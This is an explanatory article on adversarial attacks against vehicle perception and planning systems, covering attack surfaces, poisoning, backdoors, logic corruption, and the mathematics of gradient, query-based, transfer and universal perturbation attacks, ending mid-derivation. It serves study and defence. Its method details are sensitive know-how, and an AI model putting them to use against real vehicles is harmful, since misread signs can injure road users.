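# Adversarial attacks on the logic and inputs of AI decision systems in vehicles and other cyber-physical systems

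## What is an AI-based decision system in a vehicle, and where can it be attacked?

An AI-based decision system in a vehicle is the chain of sensors, software and machine-learned models that turns measurements of the road into steering, acceleration and braking. Some of these systems assist a driver who remains responsible for the car. Others drive with nobody at the wheel. The US company Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Such cars are cyber-physical systems, systems in which software reads sensors and moves machinery. Power grids and industrial plants are too, and a software error in any of them can do physical damage.

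An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to cause such an error. The attacker can target the system's decision logic or its input data. Tracing how a car processes a stop sign helps show where these attacks can occur.

### From the sign to the brakes

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a study for two European Union bodies, describes the classic design as a sequence of perception, planning and control. The open-source driving software Autoware started with much the same layout, which its *Autonomous driving stack architecture* calls the traditional robotics stack.

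Perception starts with a camera image, a grid of pixels that each consist of a few numbers for colour and brightness. These numbers go into a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula arranged in layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own factors, called weights, then adds up the products and passes the result on. The weights determine what the network does. In the type of network most common in vision, the first layers pick out edges and dark areas, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns. The network then outputs a box around part of the image and a score for each category on a fixed list. The category with the highest score becomes the label, so a detected stop sign is just a box, the words "stop sign" and a number such as 0.97.

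Signs are hard to recognize even without an attacker. The network compresses the image as it passes through the layers, and Dede and colleagues note that small objects such as signs can get lost in the process. Snow, stickers or low sun make recognition harder.

The planner works from the list of detected objects. One part of it chooses a behaviour, often from a set of permitted behaviours with rules for switching between them. For example, a stop sign ahead triggers the switch from following the lane to stopping at the line. Another part computes the path as a series of points, each with a position and a speed. In this example, the speed falls to zero at the junction. The controller then converts the path into commands. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, describes a scheme in which the throttle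 and steering carry out the planned speed and curvature, and the brakes receive a deceleration command.

In this simple chain, no later stage uses the image again. If the detector outputs "speed limit" instead of "stop sign", the planner and controller can work correctly and the car will still cross the junction without stopping.

Cars on the road also use location and map data. *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page in Tesla's owner's manual, describes a stop-sign feature that combines the forward-facing cameras with GPS data. Waymo uses a detailed map alongside its sensors, so the onboard computer can focus its processing on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. The planner may therefore receive data about a long-standing sign from both the map and the sensors, but data about a sign put up that morning from the sensors alone.

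### Where the weights come from

Developers set the network's weights by training. They collect images, attach the correct label to each and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the outputs fit the labels. The error is measured by the loss, a single number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gave to the right category. For an image of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.01 if the network gives "stop sign" a score of 0.99, and about 2.3 if it gives a score of 0.10.

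The algorithm then computes the gradient: for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each weight takes a small step in the opposite direction. With *w* for the weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for the size of the step, the rule is

*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

and the algorithm repeats it over a great many images. Developers then load the finished weights into the car. Running the trained network on new images is inference, and it normally leaves the weights as they are.

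The same calculus also gives ∂*L*/∂*x*, where *x* is the image's pixels. This gradient shows which changes to the image would increase the error fastest, and attackers use it to make very small changes that alter the answer.

Developers used to train driving systems module by module. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces a shift towards models trained as one piece, with gradients running from the final driving error back to the raw sensor data. It dates Tesla's switch to 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced the earlier stack with a single neural network running from camera input to vehicle controls. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "end-to-end" more broadly, for systems whose learned parts all serve the final driving behaviour, whether or not they still have recognisable internal stages.

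This difference matters for security because a modular system produces an explicit label, such as "stop sign", that another program can check. A pure end-to-end network may not produce one. Waymo combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that lets gradients flow through the whole model in training but also produces explicit objects and road features. A separate onboard layer checks every path the model proposes, and Waymo says it tests them against physical constraints and traffic law. This layer is a real safeguard, but it can enforce a stop only if it has information that a stop is due.

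### The logic domain and the input domain

The targets fall into two groups, the logic domain and the input domain. The logic domain is whatever computes the decision: program code, model weights, configuration and the hardware memory that holds them. The input domain is the data the system takes in, including training data as well as live sensor readings. In the example, the detector's weights and the planner's switching rules are logic, while the camera image and the labelled photographs used to train the detector are input.

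The border between the two is porous in one direction. Training turns data into weights, so false training data ends up as false logic.

The term "logic corruption" for an attack on the logic domain goes back at least to *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST Internal Report 8269). The report lists three ways to poison a model directly. In data injection, the attacker adds samples to the training set without changing the existing ones. In data manipulation, the attacker changes the labels or content of existing samples. In logic corruption, the attacker tampers with the learning algorithm, and thereby with the learning process and the model.

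NIST withdrew the draft by Tabassi and colleagues on 8 March 2023, before it became final, in favour of a new series, AI 100-2, and published the first final edition of that series in January 2024. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses different categories. It counts both injection and manipulation of training samples as data poisoning, and calls an attack in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters model poisoning. It also classifies attacks by what the attacker is able to do. In that classification, the earlier category of logic corruption corresponds to two capabilities, "model control" and "source code control". Source code control extends to third-party libraries and the random number generator used in training.

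Outside NIST, the older term "logic corruption" is still in use. Gupta and Passerone apply it to any deliberate alteration of a model's parameters or structure. Their usage is broader than the 2019 definition, which belonged to the training phase and did not clearly cover an attacker who rewrites a model's weights in a car already on the road. It is also somewhat too broad, since they discuss poisoned training data under the same heading. It is clearer to use "poisoning" for attacks that go through the training data and "logic corruption" for those that alter the learning algorithm, the code or the model itself.

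### Three surfaces and the access they require

Gupta and Passerone divide a vehicle's vision system into three attack surfaces. The data surface includes the training, testing and calibration data and the places where it is stored. The model surface includes the model's architecture, weights, configuration and runtime environment. The input surface includes the data that arrives from sensors or external connections during driving. The model surface roughly corresponds to the logic domain, and the other two make up the input domain.

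They also distinguish three kinds of access. Physical access lets an attacker rearrange objects near the road or interfere with an exposed sensor. Remote access lets them manipulate signals and messages. Privileged access lets them change stored data, weights, software or settings. An attack on the input surface usually needs only physical or remote access, and a line of sight is enough to attack a camera. Poisoning and logic corruption generally need privileged access to a data or model pipeline. An attacker can steal a model remotely by sending it many queries.

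The rule for training data has exceptions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers need no privileges to manipulate internet data that developers gather for large-scale training. Carmakers that retrain on recordings from customers' cars may be similarly vulnerable, because anyone can put an object beside a public road, where those cars may record it.

| Attack | Point of entry | Time | Access needed | Effect |
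|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Live sensor readings | Operation | Physical or remote; none to the software | The model misses, misreads or invents an object |
| Man-in-the-middle | Link between sensors and processing | Operation | A communication interface | The attacker reads, replays or alters data in transit |
| Data poisoning | Training data | Training | Usually privileged; sometimes only a public data source | The model learns something false |
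| Backdoor | Training data or training code | Training, then operation | As for poisoning, plus a chosen signal in front of the car | Normal behaviour until the signal appears |
| Logic corruption before release | Learning algorithm, code, supplied model | Training | Privileged | Every car that receives the model inherits the fault |
| Logic corruption after release | Weights, configuration, memory | Operation | Privileged, for example through an update | Wrong decisions, possibly on demand |
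| Model extraction | Model outputs | Operation | Repeated queries | A working copy for the attacker; the car behaves as before |
| Side-channel attack | Timing, power use or radiation of the hardware | Operation | Often sustained closeness to the hardware | Leaked structure or weights, useful for later attacks |

Gupta and Passerone draw two conclusions from this comparison. The first is that inputs are the most exposed surface. An attacker can use a cheap patch, printed sign or light source without access to the vehicle's internal systems, the model or its training, and can repeat the attack at another junction or on another car.

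The second conclusion is that logic corruption poses the most direct safety risk. The comparison covers only attacks aimed at the model, so it does not rank corrupted logic against a doctored stop sign. Extraction exposes the manufacturer's property, and membership inference, which aims to find out whether a given record was in the training set, exposes private data, but neither changes how the car drives. Side-channel attacks mostly prepare for other attacks. Logic corruption alters the car's decisions, and the same compromised component can be used in many vehicles. Both conclusions are judgements from a literature survey rather than measurements, and they leave open how often a misled model makes a car behave wrongly. They are persuasive as a guide to what an attacker would try first, since easy attacks that need no break-in come before harder ones.

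### What the attacker knows

An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it. Someone holding a printed sign has no access to the car's software, but may know every weight in its model if the manufacturer built it from published parts.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case to see how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker, including one who knows which defences are in place. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights,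 or the weights but not the training data.

Secrecy protects a model less than these levels suggest. In a method Tabassi and colleagues described in 2019, the attacker collects pairs of inputs and outputs from the target, trains a substitute model on them, uses a white-box attack to find inputs that mislead the substitute, and then tries those inputs on the target. This often works because inputs that mislead one model tend to mislead others. A car's owner can collect at least some of the pairs by driving past test signs and noting what the display shows.

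### How an attack differs from a software bug

An ordinary bug is a mistake in instructions that somebody wrote, so a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and test that the fault has gone. In an evasion attack, the car's code runs as its developers intended and the weights are the ones that training produced, but the answer is still wrong. Dede and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit rules of machine learning, which come from statistical analysis of large collections of data. No engineer wrote a rule for what a stop sign looks like, so there is none to correct. Developers can retrain the model on better examples, but that changes its behaviour across all images at once, and nobody can tell from the new weights whether the weakness has gone. Vassilev and colleagues add that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that cryptography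 can offer, and that most defences rest on the observation that they seem to work.

Attacks also differ from accidental failures in intent. Dede and colleagues give the example of a car that ignores a stop sign half covered in snow. This is a model failure but not an attack, and NIST's taxonomy excludes such flaws. Gupta and Passerone also distinguish attacks from the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs as roads and traffic drift away from the training data, although this can resemble tampering from the outside. Engineers can estimate the rate of accidental failure from miles driven. But an attacker looks for the rare input that makes the model fail and puts it where it will do harm, so a low rate of accidental failure is weak evidence of safety against attack.

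Logic corruption is closer to conventional hacking. The intruder may well get in through an ordinary bug or a stolen password, and conventional security can block both routes. Once inside, the intruder may change ordinary code or a few of the model's millions of weights. A reviewer can read the code but not the weights.

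## How can a change too small to notice alter a neural network's answer?

An evasion attack uses an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed so that the model gets it wrong even though the correct answer is still the same. If an attacker makes every pixel in a photograph of a stop sign about 1% lighter or darker in the right pattern, a person will still see a stop sign, but a network may classify it as a speed limit sign. Researchers call this change a perturbation.

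### The definition

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual formal version. Let *x* be the original image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, *f* the model and *δ* the perturbation. Then *x* + *δ* is an adversarial example if

‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

and a person would still put the changed image in its original class. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of the perturbation's size, and *ε* is the limit on that size. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, such as "speed limit". The condition about the human viewer is essential. Someone who paints a stop sign white also changes the model's output, but the model is then right to report no stop sign.

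Most experiments measure the size of a change with one of two norms. The max norm, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the ordinary geometric length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If 10,000 pixel values each change by 0.01, the max norm is 0.01 and the L2 norm is 1. Turning a single pixel from black (0) to white (1) also gives an L2 norm of 1, but the max norm is then 1 as well. A tight limit on the max norm therefore forces the attacker to make small changes to many pixels, while a limit on the L2 norm also permits a few conspicuous dots.

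Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. Moving a detailed picture one pixel sideways can give a large value in both, though hardly anyone would see the difference. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the max norm in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and leave better measures of visual similarity to future research.

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, describe an attacker who instead chooses a set of target labels and looks for the smallest change *δ* that moves the image into that set, for instance from "stop" to "yield". They add a mask that marks which pixels the attacker may change, since few attackers control the whole image.

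### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used a standard optimisation method to search for the smallest change to an image, measured in L2, that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In their best-known pictures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of quite different photographs, once altered, as ostriches. The average change per pixel value was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

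The group also compared these perturbations with random noise on images of handwritten digits. Noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth as large left none correctly classified.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples were extremely rare but scattered densely among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that adding up a great many inputs is enough to make a model vulnerable.

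### Many small shifts add up

Take the simplest possible model, which multiplies each pixel value *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the products. If the score *s* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is above zero, the answer is "stop sign". The attacker may move each pixel by at most *ε* and wants to move the score as far as possible. Raising a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and so does lowering a pixel with a negative weight. The best choice is therefore to move every pixel by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign, *δ*ᵢ = *ε* · sign(*w*ᵢ). The score then changes by

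Σ *w*ᵢ · *ε* · sign(*w*ᵢ) = *ε* · Σ |*w*ᵢ|

To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses all the signs.

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, for example, has 10,000 values. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and *ε* is 0.01, the change to each pixel lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and all 10,000 changes together lower it by 1.0. A score of 0.5 becomes −0.5, so the network no longer detects the stop sign, although no pixel has changed by more than three brightness steps out of 255.

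Random shifts of the same size have almost no effect. Each contribution still has a magnitude of 0.0001, but it is as likely to be negative as positive, so most of them cancel. The typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms, which gives 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The chosen pattern is therefore a hundred times as effective as a random one.

The factor of 100 is the square root of 10,000, and a similar relation holds for other numbers of inputs. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that for a linear model with *d* inputs, random noise must be roughly √*d* times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. The result also holds for non-linear models if the boundary between two classes is not too strongly curved. An earlier calculation in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*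 (2015) put the gap at a factor of 15 or more for a linear model with 2,500 inputs.

Fawzi and colleagues also found that if an attacker can use only a randomly chosen 1% of the possible directions of change, the smallest successful perturbation is about ten times as large as it is for an unrestricted attacker. In a detailed photograph, that may still be invisible. A carmaker therefore learns very little about a network's resistance to deliberate perturbations by testing it with random sensor noise, even if the network passes easily.

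Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% when each pixel's value was shifted by 0.25 in the worst direction for the model. The shift is visible, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

The most common type of unit in a deep network passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network behaves like many linear pieces joined together, though it is not linear as a whole. For a small change to the input, a linear approximation that uses the gradient in place of the weights may work well enough. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these pieces, and researchers still dispute how much of the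 weakness linearity explains.

### Climbing the loss

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear argument to any network. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∂*L*/∂*x*, keeps only the signs and moves each pixel by *ε*:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

Dreossi and colleagues point out that this is training in reverse, because the attack increases the loss that training reduces. Any software that can train a network can therefore also be used to attack it.

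A single step was often enough to change the answer. With the shift of 0.25, a more complex network for handwritten digits misread 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On small colour photographs, a shift of 0.1 on the researchers' own rescaled pixel values produced an error rate of 87%. Low confidence therefore can't be relied on to reveal such errors, and a planner that discards uncertain detections would have kept most of them.

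One large step can still miss, because the gradient at the starting image describes the loss only nearby. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh each time. Mądry and colleagues write the update as

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*ₜ) )

where *α* is the size of one step and Π is the projection. For the max norm the projection is simple: any pixel that has moved more than *ε* from its original value goes back to the limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit, repeats the step until the loss stops rising, and may run the whole procedure again from other starting points.

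The difference between one-step and multi-step attacks is clearest on a model built to resist them. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to classify small photographs using adversarial examples with their correct labels, a defence known as adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty. Testing a defence only against the one-step method may therefore make it look stronger than it is.

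The group restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all close together. From this they conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence comes from two sets of small images, and it does not rule out rare, much worse perturbations that gradient-based attacks miss.

### Bending a steering angle

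Many driving models output a number, which an attack can shift by varying amounts, rather than a label that either changes or stays the same. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) tested both kinds of output in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, using road images from a public competition run by the online school Udacity. They assumed an attacker who knew the whole model and had already taken over one of the car's electronic control units, and could therefore alter the images between the camera and the steering software.

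In the first experiment, two networks chose between left, straight and right, with 90% and 86% accuracy on clean images. The researchers tried to make the networks choose each of the two wrong directions for 300 images. For the smaller network, an L2 change of 0.82 was enough for every attempt to succeed. Spread over the roughly 49,000 values in each image, that is about one brightness step per value. For the larger network, the paper reports 121. If that network's pixels also ran from 0 to 1, a typical value would have moved by half the full range. That does not fit the near-identical pictures in the paper. The two figures may be on different scales, so they are weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that the larger network was more robust.

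The second experiment attacked the predicted angle itself. Because there was no wrong label to aim for, the researchers used the squared difference between the predicted and true angles as the loss and searched for a small perturbation that made it large. Across 100 images, the squared error grew by a median factor of 2.4, by a factor of more than 20 for one image in ten, and by a factor of 69 at most. That maximum corresponds to a roughly eightfold increase in the error of the angle. In the one example the paper shows, the prediction moved from 4.25 degrees left to 2.25 degrees left. The experiment established that small perturbations can change continuous outputs too, but a two-degree shift in one frame is far from a crash.

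### Attacks without the model

Gradient methods need the model's weights, which manufacturers normally keep secret. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks that work without them into three families: those that use the model's scores, those that use only its final label, and those that transfer from another model.

An attacker who sees the scores can estimate the gradient one pixel at a time. The attacker brightens a pixel slightly, submits the image, and calculates the slope for that pixel from the change in the score. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists an attack of this kind among the standard black-box methods. Testing each pixel of the 100-by-100 image separately would take at least 10,000 queries for one gradient, so efficient attacks have to learn more from each query. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) formulates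 the task with limits on both the size of the perturbation and the number of queries. The attacker keeps trying changes until the correct class no longer has the highest score or the queries run out.

An attacker who sees only the model's label cannot see slopes and has to search for the boundary between two classes. The method of Yuan and colleagues begins with a photograph that the model already assigns to the desired wrong class. For each pixel, the attacker notes whether that photograph is brighter or darker than the original image, and uses the resulting pattern as the direction in which to change the original. The attacker then uses one query to test whether a move in that direction reaches the wrong class. If it does, the attacker measures how far the image must move before the label changes, then reverses blocks of the pattern and keeps each reversal that shortens the distance.

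The starting photograph affects how often the attack succeeds. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, patterns taken from the desired class produced that class as the answer about 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for patterns taken from other classes. The complete attack succeeded more often than five earlier attacks at every query limit tested, from 500 to 5,000.

Such query budgets are small for an attacker with a copy of the perception software on a workbench, but large for one who has to drive past a test sign and read the dashboard for each query. Some queries are also more likely than others to give the attacker away. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that one attack designed to avoid these risky queries makes about ten million queries in all for every thousand risky ones.

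Transfer avoids the problem because the attacker works on a substitute model, or surrogate. Szegedy and colleagues saw this early on. They split a set of handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on them, so networks from different halves shared no training images. Examples made for a network from the first half produced a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design from the second half. When they enlarged the perturbations by a little over half, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of the same size produced less than 3%.

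How well an attack transfers depends on the pair of models. Stevinson and colleagues raised the transfer rate from 5% to 98% in small artificial networks by making their internal representations more alike. The hardened network tested by Mądry and colleagues kept 50% accuracy under direct attack, 64% against examples made on a separately trained copy, and 86% against examples made on an ordinarily trained version. Attacking through a surrogate model is therefore less effective than attacking the target directly, but it requires no queries to the target.

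### One perturbation for a moving camera

A car's camera delivers many frames a second, each different from the last, so a perturbation made for one frame may fail on the next. Chernikova and colleagues needed about 5 seconds per image to compute a perturbation for their smaller direction network and 25 for the larger, which is much too slow for live video.

A universal perturbation removes this obstacle, because the attacker computes a single pattern in advance and adds it to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a pattern *v* with a norm below a set limit that changes the label of most natural images:

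‖*v*‖ ≤ *ξ* and P( *f*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *f*(*x*) ) ≥ 1 − *q*

Here *ξ* is the size limit, P is the probability over images drawn at random, and *q* is the share of failures the attacker accepts. To build the pattern, the researchers went through a set of sample images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest further change that did, then shrank the total back to the limit. They repeated this until the pattern changed the labels of enough images in the set.

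"Universal adversarial perturbations" describes patterns that can each change a network's labels when added to many different images. The patterns were computed from 10,000 images for six networks and tested on 50,000 others. With no pixel value moving by more than 10 steps out of 255, a single pattern changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. A pattern made for the network VGG-19 also changed more than half the labels on each of the other five. An attacker could therefore prepare a pattern without having access to the target model or knowing what the camera will see.

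Driving models are vulnerable to the same idea. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) computed one pattern per driving clip, meant to steer the car right and speed it up at the same time. With a limit of two brightness steps, it shifted one simulator-trained model's steering by 29 degrees and its speed by 22 km/h on average. The fast gradient sign method shifted the steering by only 1 degree, even with a new perturbation for every frame. On real road footage, with a different model and a limit of five steps, the pattern shifted steering by 3.5 degrees and speed by 11 km/h.

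These figures come from tests in which the attacker in effect knew the drive beforehand, because Zhang and colleagues optimised each pattern on the same clip, of 15 to 66 frames, that they then used to measure its effect. The footage was also recorded, so the car in it could not respond to the attack. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) criticised this practice of testing attacks on static images or fixed views, because in a moving car each wrong command changes the camera's next view.

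*Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who knew less in advance. The attack targeted software that detects vehicles and follows them from frame to frame, in seven maps of a driving simulator. With the weaker of two detectors, a perturbation updated at every frame cut a combined detection and tracking score from 53–56% to 15–17%. A universal pattern computed on one map also degraded tracking on the others, though generally by less. It filled the picture with small false detections, mostly of birds with one detector and chairs with the other. A driving system that mainly tracks vehicles can filter out many of these, which weakens the attack unless the attacker designs the pattern to produce false cars.

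## Are neural networks vulnerable by their nature?

Small perturbations have misled nearly every ordinary network that researchers attacked in this way. Better training can produce a network that resists them if the weakness lies in particular weights, but no training can do so if the weakness follows from the geometry of images.

"Vulnerable by nature" can mean that every possible classifier is vulnerable, that the usual network designs are vulnerable even before training, that the usual training algorithm finds fragile solutions even though robust ones exist, or that the features a network learns make it vulnerable. All four claims can be true at once, but they rest on different evidence and suggest different remedies.

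### Any classifier on high-dimensional data

The most general claim is a matter of geometry. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat an image with *n* values between 0 and 1 as a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. A classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label. Suppose the "stop sign" region takes up at most half of the cube, and let *U* be the highest density that stop-sign images reach anywhere, where 1 is the density of an even spread over the whole cube. The theorem concerns a stop-sign image drawn at random. With a probability of at least

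1 − *U* · (1 − Φ(√(2π) · *ε*))

the classifier either mislabels this image already or changes its label after some perturbation with an L2 norm of at most *ε*. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

A class spread evenly over half of the cube has *U* = 2. With *ε* = 1, the formula gives at least 98.8% for any type of classifier. A perturbation of that size changes each value by only 0.001 if it is spread evenly over an image with a million values.

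The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which describes how fast a region grows when a thin layer is added around it. If a region fills at least half of a cube with many dimensions, then the region and all points within a distance *ε* of it together fill almost the whole cube, even if *ε* is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal. The points with labels other than "stop sign" form such a region. Stop-sign images can therefore be farther than *ε* from every point with another label only if they are concentrated in the small volume that remains.

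Neighbouring pixels in real images usually have similar values, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube, and *U* may be so large that the formula guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues illustrated this by enlarging handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the smallest perturbation no classifier can withstand then grows in proportion to the image's L2 norm, so more pixels alone do not make images easier to attack.

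The complexity of the images seems to matter more than the number of values in them. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as the 3,072 in the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection. Yet classifiers for the photographs were far easier to mislead, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm, and nobody knows the distribution of real images.

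Another limitation of the theorem is that its definition of an adversarial example doesn't depend on what a person would see, so a perturbation counts even if it has turned the picture into something else. The guarantee is also weak for the max norm unless pixel values may change by a large part of their range.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the even spread with a different assumption. They suppose that a generator turns *d* random numbers, each from a normal distribution, into an image, and that it does so smoothly: a change of length *r* in the random numbers changes the image by at most *L* · *r*. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier a perturbation of size *η* or less can change the label of at least this share of them:

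1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(*η*/*L*)²/2)

For *η* = 2*L* the share is 83%. If the images are scaled so that their average norm matches that of the random numbers, about √*d*, and *L* is 1, a perturbation with *η* = 2*L* has 20% of the norm of a typical image when *d* is 100, and 2% when *d* is 10,000.

This approach also gives one explanation of transfer. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share *δ* of the images, the guaranteed share of images with a perturbation that changes both labels is only 2*δ* lower than the guarantee for one classifier. With 5% disagreement, it falls from 83% to 73%. Two accurate classifiers must agree on most images, so they have some perturbations in common. The theorem does not guarantee that an attacker who works on one model will find them.

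Most of the weakness observed in neural networks must have a source other than this geometry. On CIFAR-10, when a trained generator approximates the real distribution, the theory predicts that a perturbation with 10% of an image's norm is enough to change the label of a quarter of the images, whatever the classifier. Perturbations of only about 0.02% were enough for the ordinary networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested, and about 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The theoretical limit therefore leaves room for a network 50 times as robust as the best one in the test, although the limit may be loose and perhaps no classifier can reach it.

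Some related proofs start instead from a classifier's mistakes on clean images. If it misclassifies even a small share of them, and the images have many dimensions, then most other images may lie close to a misclassified one. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes these results from the rarer ones that hold even for a classifier that makes no errors on clean images. Greater accuracy could reduce the first kind of vulnerability but not the second.

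### The usual designs, before any training

A convolutional network, the type most common in vision, applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that if such a network has random weights and two possible answers, then for any given image, a single step along the gradient changes the answer with a probability of at least 95%. The length of the step does not depend on the size of the image. An image's norm grows with the square root of the number of its values, so the change becomes relatively smaller as images get larger. Apart from a constant factor, this step is the smallest that could be expected to work.

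The argument combines three facts about these networks, each of which holds with high probability. The output, whose sign gives the answer, is within some constant *a* of zero. Its gradient has a length of at least *C*. Within a distance of 2*a*/*C* from the image, the gradient changes by at most *C*/3, so its length stays above 2*C*/3. Following the gradient over that distance moves the output by at least (2*a*/*C*) · (2*C*/3) = 4*a*/3, which is enough to change its sign. A large random network is therefore close enough to linear over short distances for the linear argument to apply.

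The proof applies only to networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth units, and layers that do not widen much from one to the next. The smoothness condition excludes the common unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for it too. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) did not need the limit on width, but it proved only that larger perturbations exist and gave no method for finding them. The constants in the new theorem depend on the network's design, so the theorem does not give a perturbation size in brightness steps.

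A more basic objection is that an untrained network has not learned to recognize stop signs, so its answers are arbitrary and changing one is not an error in any useful sense. Training then replaces the random weights, which could reduce or increase the weakness. The theorem does establish that the convolutional design provides no resistance of its own, so any resistance has to come from training.

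### The solutions that gradient descent finds

A large network can usually fit its training images with many different sets of weights, and the training algorithm tends to end at some of these rather than others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. The claim is that gradient descent, the step-by-step rule used in training, leads to fragile solutions even though robust ones exist.

Fawzi and colleagues provide some theoretical support for the second half of that claim. They describe a classifier that replaces the incoming image with the nearest one that the generator can produce, then classifies the replacement. They first measure the perturbations that the original classifier withstands when the altered image must also come from the generator. They proved that the new classifier withstands arbitrary perturbations at least half that large. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were 20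 to 30 times as robust under that restriction as without it, so the construction could in principle make them at least ten times as robust to arbitrary perturbations. It requires an accurate generator and an exact search for the nearest image, which would be difficult to achieve on a computer in a moving car.

Theoretical results differ on whether gradient descent produces robust networks. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reviews results on gradient flow, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps. For a broad family of networks, gradient flow moves towards solutions that satisfy the basic conditions for a large margin. But this margin is defined in terms of the size of the weights, so a large margin doesn't guarantee a large distance between the images and the decision boundary. Groups led by Frei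 and by Melamed proved that in some settings training ends with a network less robust than it could be. Min and Vidal (2025) found the opposite for clustered data and a modified type of unit.

Smorodinsky and colleagues asked how long training takes even when it is heading for the right place. Their network has two units and two training examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each example. After *t* steps the boundary is at

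*x*\* = (*b*₂ − *b*₁) / (*w*₁ − *w*₂)

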